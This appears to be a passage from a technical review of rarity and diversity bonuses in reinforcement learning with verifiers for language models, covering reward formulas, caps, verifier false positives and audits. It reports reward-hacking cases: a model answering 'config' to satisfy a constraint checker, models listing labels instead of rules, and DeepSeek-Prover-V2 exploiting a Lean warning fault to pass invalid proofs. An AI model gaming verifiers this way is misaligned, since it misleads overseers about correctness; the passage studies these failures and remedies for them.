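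An entropy bonus adds −β · log π(y) to the reward of output y, which favours unlikely outputs whether or not they are correct. If the policy could be any distribution, the best one under this objective would make each correct string e^(1/β) times as likely as each wrong one. With β = 0.01, that factor is about 10⁴³. But if only one string in 10⁵⁰ is correct, the wrong strings together still get almost all the probability. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy under an entropy bonus gives some probability to every action, including very bad ones.

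Real training stays far from that optimum because it starts from a competent model and changes it only to a limited extent. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) still finds that an entropy bonus lowers correctness, and argues that only diversity among correct outputs is worth having. In the comparison by Plyusov and colleagues, however, the entropy bonus raised GRPO's coverage without lowering pass@1. Differential smoothing, which encourages diversity only among correct outputs, raised coverage further.

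### Adding the bonus or multiplying by it

Let r be the verifier's result and u an output's rarity, from 0 for the most likely output in the group to 1 for the least likely. A trainer can add the bonus, giving r + β · u, or multiply by it, giving r · (1 + β · u). The table compares the two for a group of four outputs with β = 0.3:

| Output | Rarity u | Reward, added | Advantage, added | Reward, multiplied | Advantage, multiplied |
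|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.27 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Common correct | 1/3 | 1.1 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Rare correct | 2/3 | 1.2 | 1.07 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Rare wrong | 1 | 0.3 | −0.68 | 0 | −1.00 |

Both forms reward the rare correct output more than the common one. The added form also penalises the rare wrong output about half as much as the common wrong one.

If all four outputs are wrong, the multiplied form gives each a reward of 0 and the policy doesn't change. The added form gives rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The rarest wrong output is then reinforced more strongly than the rare correct output in the table, and the verifier doesn't affect the update. A smaller β wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. On the hardest problems almost every group is entirely wrong, so nearly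 all training on them would favour unlikely text.

The added form can reinforce wrong outputs even when the group contains a correct one. Suppose only one output in a group of 32 is correct, and it is also the most likely. With β = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.18, and the 13 rarest wrong outputs have higher rewards than that. Their advantages are positive, so the update makes them more likely.

The gate prevents this whether the bonus is multiplied or added, as long as only correct outputs receive it. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, r · (1 + β · u) equals r + β · u · r, which adds a bonus only to correct outputs. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses the additive form. It scores how unlikely each correct output's reasoning is under a frozen copy of the starting model, compares the scores among the correct outputs for that problem, and adds the result to their rewards.

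Few studies directly compare the added and multiplied forms, and those that do use other bonuses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which introduced DARLING, compared adding and multiplying quality and diversity scores on open-ended requests with no verifier. Multiplying did better on one of three benchmarks and about as well on the other two. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a verifier with a score for resembling human solutions. The choice made little difference in bug fixing but a large one in a coding task where the model could easily learn to cheat the verifier. Adding the scores let a cheating solution keep the verifier's reward, while multiplying them removed that reward when the solution scored low for resemblance.

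However, GX-Chen's group point out that multiplying can rank a diverse but less accurate policy above a more accurate one. For example, let the reward be correctness times the average distance from the other samples, with a distance of 1 between different answers. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 0, because its samples never differ. A policy that gives that answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half scores 0.25. The "1 +" in r · (1 + β · u) prevents this reversal unless β is above 2.

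The unlikeliness reward has a milder version of the problem, since a less accurate group can earn slightly more in total. In a group of 32 outputs, the total reward is 14.9 when only the 16 least likely are correct and 14.7 when only the 18 most likely are correct.

### Skipped groups and caps

A second safeguard is to skip uniform groups before applying the bonus, as He and colleagues do. In an all-wrong group, the gate already sets every reward to 0, so skipping only saves computation. In an all-correct group, the bonus makes the rewards differ, so a filter that looks for identical rewards removes the group only if it runs before the bonus is applied.

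In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) train on all-correct groups instead of skipping them. They give a novelty bonus only to correct outputs, and consider this restriction essential because the bonus would otherwise reward "diverse failures". The less a correct output's embedding resembles that of any earlier output for the same problem or any other output in the group, the larger its bonus. They add the bonus to the advantage after GRPO has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, so the division can't magnify it and no correct output is penalized for being common. In an all-correct group, GRPO's own advantages are 0, so every output gets a small positive advantage and the most novel gets the largest.

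On Qwen3-1.7B, this bonus alone raised average pass@1 from GRPO's 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. These results don't show how much the all-correct groups contributed to the gains, but they suggest that such groups are usable if the trainer adds the bonus late enough.

A cap limits how far rarity can outweigh correctness. The unlikeliness reward can reduce a correct output's reward by at most 25%. Inverse probability scaling sets a floor on the estimated frequency, and a floor of 0.2 limits the reward for a correct answer to 5. Sinha and colleagues tested floors of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 on the causal graph task. In groups of eight, an answer's share is at least 0.125, so the two lower floors had no effect and recovery was 27.5%. A floor of 0.2 raised it to 42.0%. That floor also improved results in groups of 16 and 64 but worsened them in groups of 32. A cap can improve results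 considerably, but the best value is hard to predict.

Other exploration bonuses have caps for the same reason. *CDE* (2025) rewards outputs that are surprising under the policy, and warns that this could encourage surprising but poor ones. It therefore limits the bonus to a fraction of the original reward. With a verifier that returns 0 or 1, only correct outputs can receive the bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) limits how much its exploration bonus can change an output's advantage, so that the bonus can't overwhelm the verifier's signal.

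A method without a verifier can't limit its bonus to solutions verified as correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) trains a model on the consistency of its own reasoning and adds a bonus for low token probabilities. It includes a penalty to stop a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating that bonus. The penalty limits the size of the bonus but doesn't separate rare insights from mistakes that are equally unlikely.

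### Paying for a different wrong answer

Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, deliberately reward some wrong answers. Their model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, makes two attempts at each mathematics problem in one output, reflecting on the first before it writes the second. The first attempt earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The second earns:

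- 1 if it is correct
- 0.1 if it is wrong but differs from the first answer
- 0 if it is wrong and repeats the first answer

The small reward discourages the model from restating its first attempt. If that attempt was wrong, repeating it is certain to fail, but a different answer might be right. This reason for rewarding novelty doesn't apply to rarity in general.

Correctness also remains the largest part of the reward. Suppose the model's only alternative to its first answer is certainly wrong. Switching earns 0.1, while keeping the first answer earns an expected reward equal to its probability of being correct. The model therefore gains by switching only if that probability is below 10%.

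The size of the bonus matters because the trainer subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It averages second attempts that followed a correct first attempt separately from those that followed a wrong one. If all the second attempts in one of these sets are wrong and half of them repeat the first answer, the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation would make them +1 and −1, the same as for correct and wrong answers in an evenly split group.

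After training, the second attempt did better than the first on MATH-500 at every number of samples tested. Pavlenko and colleagues don't report a run without the 0.1 bonus, so its contribution is unknown.

### What a gate can't prevent

The gate controls which outputs can earn a bonus, but the policy can still shift toward unwanted outputs among those that qualify. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Its training requests include constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The verifier checks only these constraints, not whether the response answers the request. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, answered only "config" and passed.

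To encourage real answers, the researchers tried a bonus for responses to which the starting model assigned a high probability given the request without its constraints. The bonus was at most 0.1 and went only to responses that met at least one constraint. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rated response quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met (%) | Response quality | Average length (tokens) | Average log-likelihood per token |
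|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 | −1.50 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 | −5.91 |
| Verifier and gated likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 | −0.68 |
| Verifier and likelihood range | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 | −1.42 |

With the gated bonus, the model wrote long, repetitive responses, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Training with the verifier alone had already reduced quality to 2.16, so the bonus didn't cause most of the loss. The bonus mainly replaced very short answers with very long ones.

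This bonus rewarded likely text, so a rarity bonus wouldn't encourage the same repetition. But the experiment shows that neither a gate nor a small cap keeps accepted outputs sensible. Applying the formula to the likelihoods in the table shows that the bonus rose from about 0.02 to 0.05, a tiny change compared with the full verifier reward of 1. When most outputs in a group satisfy the verifier equally well, even a difference that small can determine which ones gain probability.

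The run that used only the verifier shows the risk of rewarding rarity more directly. Its responses became much less likely under the starting model and much worse. A bonus for accepted responses with low likelihood would have favoured the kind of response that was already replacing useful answers.

To address this, Yoon and colleagues gave a fixed bonus only to responses within a range of likelihoods. The lower limit is the likelihood of a response that the starting model wrote with the constraints, and the upper limit is that of one it wrote without them. Responses above the range receive nothing. This kept quality at its original level, but the model met far fewer constraints than it did with the verifier alone. A stronger KL penalty also restored quality, but it removed nearly all the improvement in meeting constraints, which reached only 23.0%.

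A rarity bonus could use a similar limit and stop increasing once an output becomes too unlikely under the starting model. However, a useful new method may be just as unlikely as an odd piece of text.

### Valid but odd solutions

Lean accepts far fewer outputs than a program that checks for emojis, but it still accepts many peculiar proofs. Suppose the policy has a 0.01 probability of adding a line that proves 2 + 2 = 4 and is never used. The proof with that line is still valid but about a hundred times less likely than the proof without it. A proof can also become rarer by taking a needless detour, proving the same fact twice or using confusing names. These changes do little harm to someone who only needs the theorem proved, but more to someone who wants to understand the proof, and the policy may learn habits that don't help it prove anything else.

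The model used to measure rarity affects how long such habits last. The unlikeliness reward uses the current policy, so an odd habit loses its bonus as it becomes common. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* prefers a frozen model because ranks under the current policy change during training, which it argues weakens the diversity signal. But an odd habit that starts out rare under a frozen model stays rare by that measure, so it can keep receiving the bonus even after most outputs show it.

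The published measures of diversity don't separate new methods from odd writing. He et al. counted unique proofs, so a proof with a useless extra line counts as new. The scores that Li et al. report for correct solutions alone don't make this distinction either. For one of their Qwen2.5 models, the unlikeliness reward increased the distance between embeddings, but a measure of distinct word sequences fell from 0.52 before training to 0.30, compared with 0.41 with GRPO. Neither score measures whether a person could follow the argument.

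Readability therefore needs its own test. Readers could compare accepted solutions to the same problem from models trained with and without the bonus, not knowing which model wrote each one. For Lean proofs, a program could delete each line in turn and rerun the checker. The share of lines it can delete without breaking the proof would measure padding directly.

Some researchers already add other safeguards to the gate. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that a reward for diversity alone invites irrelevant, malformed, wordy or only superficially different responses. It rewards diversity only above a quality threshold and explicitly penalises exploiting the reward. The human-resemblance score in *Right in the Right Way* could also discourage odd proofs, but it might penalise a correct method because few people use it.

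## When the verifier accepts an invalid solution

The correctness gate doesn't distinguish valid solutions from *accepted errors*, which are invalid outputs that the verifier marks correct. Training rewards both, and a rarity bonus gives a larger reward to whichever is less likely. Even a verifier that rarely makes mistakes can cause trouble on hard problems, where valid solutions are few and nearly every output is a wrong one that the verifier might accept.

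Let q be the share of outputs that are truly correct. Suppose the verifier accepts all of these, and also accepts a share ε of the invalid ones. The invalid share of the accepted outputs is then

ε(1 − q) / (q + ε(1 − q))

| Truly correct outputs (q) | Invalid share, ε = 1% | Invalid share, ε = 0.1% | Invalid share, ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
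| 1% | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 512 | 84% | 34% | 4.9% |

When the policy's solve rate q equals the verifier's false-positive rate ε, about half of the accepted outputs are invalid. Problems that the policy solves once in 512 attempts matter most for pass@512. On these problems, the invalid share stays below 5% only if the verifier accepts no more than about one in 10,000 invalid outputs.

### How a bonus changes the weight on errors

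Errors' share of the total reward depends far more on the success rate q than on the unlikeliness bonus. The unlikeliness reward gives the most likely accepted output 0.75 and the rarest at most 1, so an error can receive at most a third more than a valid solution. When q and ε are both 1%, errors' share would rise from 50% to 57% if every error received the maximum reward and every valid solution the minimum. With q = 50% and the same ε, it would rise from 1.0% to 1.3%.

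Inverse probability scaling without a cap gives every distinct accepted outcome the same total reward, however often it appears. If there is one valid outcome and one kind of accepted error, the error receives half of the total reward even if it makes up only 1% of the accepted outputs.

Subtracting the group average can make this worse. Suppose a group of 32 contains 16 copies of one valid outcome, one invalid output that the verifier accepts, and 15 rejected outputs. The valid outputs are the 16 most likely, and the accepted invalid output is the least likely. The table gives the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation, which scales them all equally.

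| Reward rule | Average advantage of a valid output | Advantage of the error | Error's share of all positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 6% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.37 | 0.56 | 9% |
| Inverse frequency, floor of 0.2 | 0.84 | 3.84 | 22% |
| Inverse frequency, no floor | 0 | 30 | 100% |

Without a floor on the frequency, the update reinforces only the invalid solution, provided the trainer counts it as a separate outcome. If the trainer compares only final answers, a lucky guess and a sound derivation with the same final answer have the same frequency and earn the same reward.

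On the hardest problems, the unlikeliness reward adds almost no risk, because groups rarely contain more than one accepted output, and a single accepted output gets the same advantage as under plain GRPO. F-GRPO and pass@k training increase the risk because they give hard problems more weight relative to easy ones. α-DPG is also vulnerable, because its target still includes invalid solutions from the starting model that the verifier accepts. With q = 1/512 and ε = 1%, 84% of the target would be invalid.

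The bonus favours accepted errors only if they are rarer than valid solutions to the same problem, which is an assumption. An error that passes by chance may well be rare, but a shortcut that passes the verifier on many problems can become the policy's most likely output, and the bonus would then reward it less than a valid solution. *PiCSAR* finds that correct solutions tend to be highly probable, which supports the assumption indirectly. A direct test would recheck accepted outputs with a stricter method and report the invalid share at each likelihood rank. No published study of the unlikeliness reward appears to report this.

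### What Lean's kernel guarantees

He et al. say theorem proving has a "perfect verifier". That description fits one part of Lean, its *kernel*. Lean's front end turns the text of a proof into a complete chain of elementary logical steps, and the kernel, a much smaller program, checks each step against fixed rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, a proof that passes shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms used. An accepted proof can still be worthless if the statement is wrong, if someone has added an assumption, or if the surrounding software reports success without a kernel check.

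Misstated theorems are common. For natural numbers, Lean defines both 3 − 5 and division by zero as 0, so a careless translation can make a hard problem trivial or false. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a post on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) lists both as frequent faults in benchmark problems, along with missing conditions. Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because anything follows from them. He et al. took most of their training theorems from a collection that other researchers had translated automatically from natural language. They kept only statements that an earlier search had proved, which excludes false statements but not trivially true ones.

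Added assumptions can also lead a verifier to accept an invalid proof. Rute and Zhu (2025) discuss benchmark problems written with contradictory axioms, which a model could use to prove anything. They also identify a wrongly stated problem in miniF2F that one prover apparently exploited. A proof can also change what a theorem means. One forum user redefined the square-root sign and got Lean to accept that √2 = 2. A second program detected the change by comparing the final statement with a trusted copy.

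The third weakness is in the software around the kernel. A trainer usually runs Lean through a wrapper and reads its messages. If the wrapper treats the absence of errors as success, any fault that hides an error message causes an invalid proof to be rewarded. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described such a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug let the security company display a very short bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The complete formal proof that Anthropic had announced is 13 million lines long. Lean's developers included a fix in the next release candidate.

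### The case of DeepSeek-Prover-V2

A language model found a fault of this kind during training. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) introduced two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems stated in Lean, the large model solved 49 of 658 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The small model, in a mode without written reasoning, solved 23, including 13 that the large model didn't solve. The paper presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning and attributed the 13 solutions to an unusual technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, which the large model didn't use. This looked like what a rarity bonus is meant to encourage, an uncommon method that solves problems the common ones can't.

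Lean users tested the paper's two example proofs almost at once and found that each left a step unfinished (Jiang, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread on the same forum). Lean normally warns about such gaps, but a fault in the front end of the old version that DeepSeek used hid the warning, and the kernel never checked the proofs. The technique the paper had praised helped trigger the fault. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project earlier, wrote that the previous prover's checking relied on warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. Rute stressed that the kernel was not at fault and that newer versions of Lean had already fixed the problem.

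The main results changed little. Users rechecked the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published and found one invalid. On 3 June 2025 George Tsoukalas, who was verifying the results for PutnamBench, reported that all 49 submitted proofs had passed a stricter checker, but that two of the theorem statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than intended. The corrected count was 47 of 657.

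In August 2025, users in the thread reported that a revised paper acknowledged the fault and that the small model had used it on several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek had also withdrawn the invalid miniF2F proof. The revision still described the behaviour as absent from the large model's outputs, but one user noticed that the large model's miniF2F total had dropped by one and inferred that this model had written the withdrawn proof. The thread doesn't establish how many of the 13 extra problems the small model had actually solved.

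These counts fit the base-rate calculation. The large model solved about 90% of the miniF2F problems, and 1 of the 439 published proofs was invalid. The small model solved 3.5% of the PutnamBench problems, and at least 2 of its 23 accepted proofs were invalid. The comparison mixes two models and two ways of generating proofs, so it only illustrates the effect.

The case also bears on the original evidence for the unlikeliness reward, because He and colleagues used the Lean wrapper released with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the one that relied on warning messages. Xin had not seen the offending step in any of that model's proofs, so the unlikeliness reward results may be unaffected. But the training rewarded unusual proofs based on the same kind of check. Running the accepted proofs through a stricter checker and sorting any failures by likelihood rank would show whether errors were more common among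 the rare proofs.

Scores on PutnamBench have risen greatly since then. On its product page, *Aleph prover*, Logical Intelligence claims machine-checked proofs of all 672 problems as of August 2026. If the claim holds, every formal statement in the benchmark has a proof, but some statements may still not match their competition problems.

### Right answers from flawed reasoning

When a verifier compares only final answers, its error rate ε depends on how easily a faulty argument can reach the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, a random guess succeeds half the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniform guess succeeds one time in 1,000. Real mistakes lead to some answers more often than others. A model that guesses small whole numbers will often be right when the answer is 2 and almost never when it is 809.

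Even a rate of 0.1% can distort measurements of coverage. A model that guessed AIME answers uniformly at random would have a pass@128 of about 12% and a pass@512 of about 40%. In training, if sound derivations for a problem also appeared once in 1,000 attempts, half of the accepted solutions to it would be lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues found sound derivations for rarely solved GSM8K problems, which shows that the model could solve them. This doesn't measure the risk, because other accepted attempts may still have been faulty. School problems also give a model few steps to get wrong. It would be more useful to measure the share of accepted attempts with unsound reasoning on hard contest problems, grouped by how often the model solves each problem. That could show whether flawed reasoning helped cause the unlikeliness reward's poor results in natural-language mathematics.

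Accepted errors can also be systematic. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites experiments in which a model had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether an answer labelled those examples correctly, and trained models often listed the labels instead of giving a rule. This shortcut doesn't depend on luck, so its success rate can approach 100%.

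### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues worked out when training on such a verifier does harm. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and h the share of accepted outputs that are errors. The verifier's average reward is p, but the probability of a truly correct output is p(1 − h). For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 10% to 30%, reward goes up and correctness falls from 45% to 42%. In general, correctness falls whenever

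p · (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) · (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as invalid solutions replace valid ones among accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained from a higher acceptance rate.

Whether h grows depends on two effects. First, errors earn reward in proportion to their share, so they help push the update towards more errors. Second, updates that favour valid outputs over rejected ones may favour errors even more, or may make errors less likely, depending on what they have in common with valid solutions.

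Moya and colleagues give the simplest case, a softmax policy with one valid answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. If their probabilities are g, e and 1 − p, where p = g + e, then

d/dt log(e / g) = (1 − p)(e − g)

The more common of the two accepted answers gains on the other. This is the same effect that makes ordinary training lose rare correct answers, and here it is useful because it also suppresses rare errors. A rarity bonus removes that protection. In the earlier three-answer example, suppose that the rare "correct" answer, with probability 0.05, is really an accepted error:

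| Steps taken | Accepted, ordinary reward | Truly correct, ordinary reward | Accepted, inverse probability scaling | Truly correct, inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.509 | 0.770 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.668 | 0.616 | 0.845 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.895 | 0.465 |

With inverse probability scaling, acceptance keeps rising after the first step while correctness falls. The policy trained with the bonus scores 14 points higher on acceptance but 24 points lower on correctness. The equation treats each answer as separate, with its own score, but a language model's outputs share parameters, so an error in a real model may become more likely even while it is rare.

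In a simulation by Moya and colleagues without any rarity bonus, the starting share of errors made a similar difference. When 10% of accepted responses were errors at the start, correctness improved along with reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout the recorded period. A bonus that makes a rare error more common early in training could therefore move a policy from the harmless case towards the harmful one, although nobody appears to have tested this.

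### Why training data can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor can't be guaranteed to tell whether the verifier has accepted errors if it reads only the records of training, such as the outputs, their rewards and probabilities, and the gradients. Two versions of a task can have the same verifier even though every accepted output is correct in the first and some are errors in the second. Since training uses only the verifier's rewards, both versions produce the same records. The monitor must therefore give the same result for both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first version or misses the errors in the second.

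Knowing that the verifier makes errors doesn't tell a monitor which accepted outputs are invalid. For any accepted output, the monitor's guess about its validity will be wrong at least half the time in some version of the task that fits the records. No rule based on the records can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct outputs, because an output that is invalid in one version is valid in another. This limit applies to penalties for drifting from the starting model and to likelihood ranks, which the trainer computes from the same records. Neither a high nor a low probability therefore proves that an accepted output is valid.

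These are worst-case results. Knowledge about the task from outside the training records can rule out some of the versions. For example, a mathematician has good reason to suspect a one-line proof of a famously hard theorem, and a program can apply that kind of rule.

### What partial auditing corrects

An *audit* adds that outside information by determining whether an accepted output is valid. Moya and colleagues use audits to compute a correction that lowers the probability of the errors found. This correction alone might also suppress valid outputs that resemble the errors, so they remove the part that would slow growth in the total probability of accepted outputs. If that total grows as before and errors lose probability, valid outputs must gain what the errors lose. The guarantee holds for very small steps, and only if the correction pushes away from errors more strongly than the verifier's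 reward pushes towards them.

They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, in a task of replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected ones. The results below come from test prompts after 20 rounds of training:

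| Training | Truly correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2 |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2 |
| GRPO, auditing all accepted outputs | 97.2 |

The verifier accepted 99.4% of plain GRPO's outputs, including some that copied the hint. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, probably because the errors were all of this one kind, so penalizing a few discouraged the rest. The rare errors that a rarity bonus might reward could each have a different cause, in which case auditing one would reveal little about the others. The experiment also included no rarity bonus, its errors were common from the start, and its audits were always right.

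Auditing a quarter of the accepted solutions requires many checks in a larger run. One pass through He and colleagues' 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, produces 307,200 proofs. If the verifier accepts half of them, the audit covers about 38,000. A computer can check that many formal proofs, but people can't read that many solutions in ordinary language.

### Remedies for rare outputs

A stricter second check is the obvious first step for formal proofs. The tools that Lean users applied to DeepSeek's proofs check that the theorem exists in Lean's records, that it uses only standard axioms and that its statement matches a trusted copy. Rute notes that a standard tool for rechecking exported proofs would have missed this fault on its own, because Lean had never exported the invalid theorem. Another forum user recommended the safest possible checking during training, since a model that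 happens to find a loophole will keep using it.

Only accepted outputs need the second check, which limits the extra computation. If it caught 90% of the invalid solutions that passed the first check, ε would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and on a problem with q = 1% the invalid share of accepted outputs would fall from 50% to 9%. Neither check would detect a misstated theorem if the trusted copy contained the same mistake. Users have tested these tools on finished proofs, and the tools detected the known invalid one, but they don't seem to have been tested during training with a rarity bonus.

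Errors do the most damage in the outputs that earn the largest bonuses, so auditing those outputs would be the best use of effort, but auditing only those would miss errors in the rest. Moya and colleagues' method for estimating the correction from a sample needs every accepted output to have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. It then divides each audited error's contribution by that chance. A trainer could audit half of the outputs with the largest bonuses and 5% of the others, then multiply the contributions of any errors by 2 and 20, respectively. The multiplier of 20 makes the estimate noisy, so a single correction might be in the wrong direction. Moya and colleagues tested the method only with equal audit chances for all accepted outputs.

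The third option is to withhold the bonus where the verifier is weak. If a is the share of outputs accepted on a problem and ε is known, the invalid share of the accepted outputs is

ε(1 − a) / ((1 − ε)a)

If the verifier accepts 1% of invalid solutions (ε = 1%), keeping the invalid share of accepted outputs below 10% would mean giving the bonus only on problems where the verifier accepts more than about 9% of outputs. With ε = 0.01%, the threshold would be about 0.1%, so the trainer could give the bonus on nearly every problem the policy can solve. A group of eight or 32 outputs is too small to estimate such low rates, so the trainer would have to pool attempts from several passes or sample the starting model beforehand. The trainer would also need an audit to estimate ε, which can differ between problems. No published experiment appears to have tried this rule. It would restrict only the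 bonus, and invalid solutions that the verifier accepts would still receive the ordinary reward.
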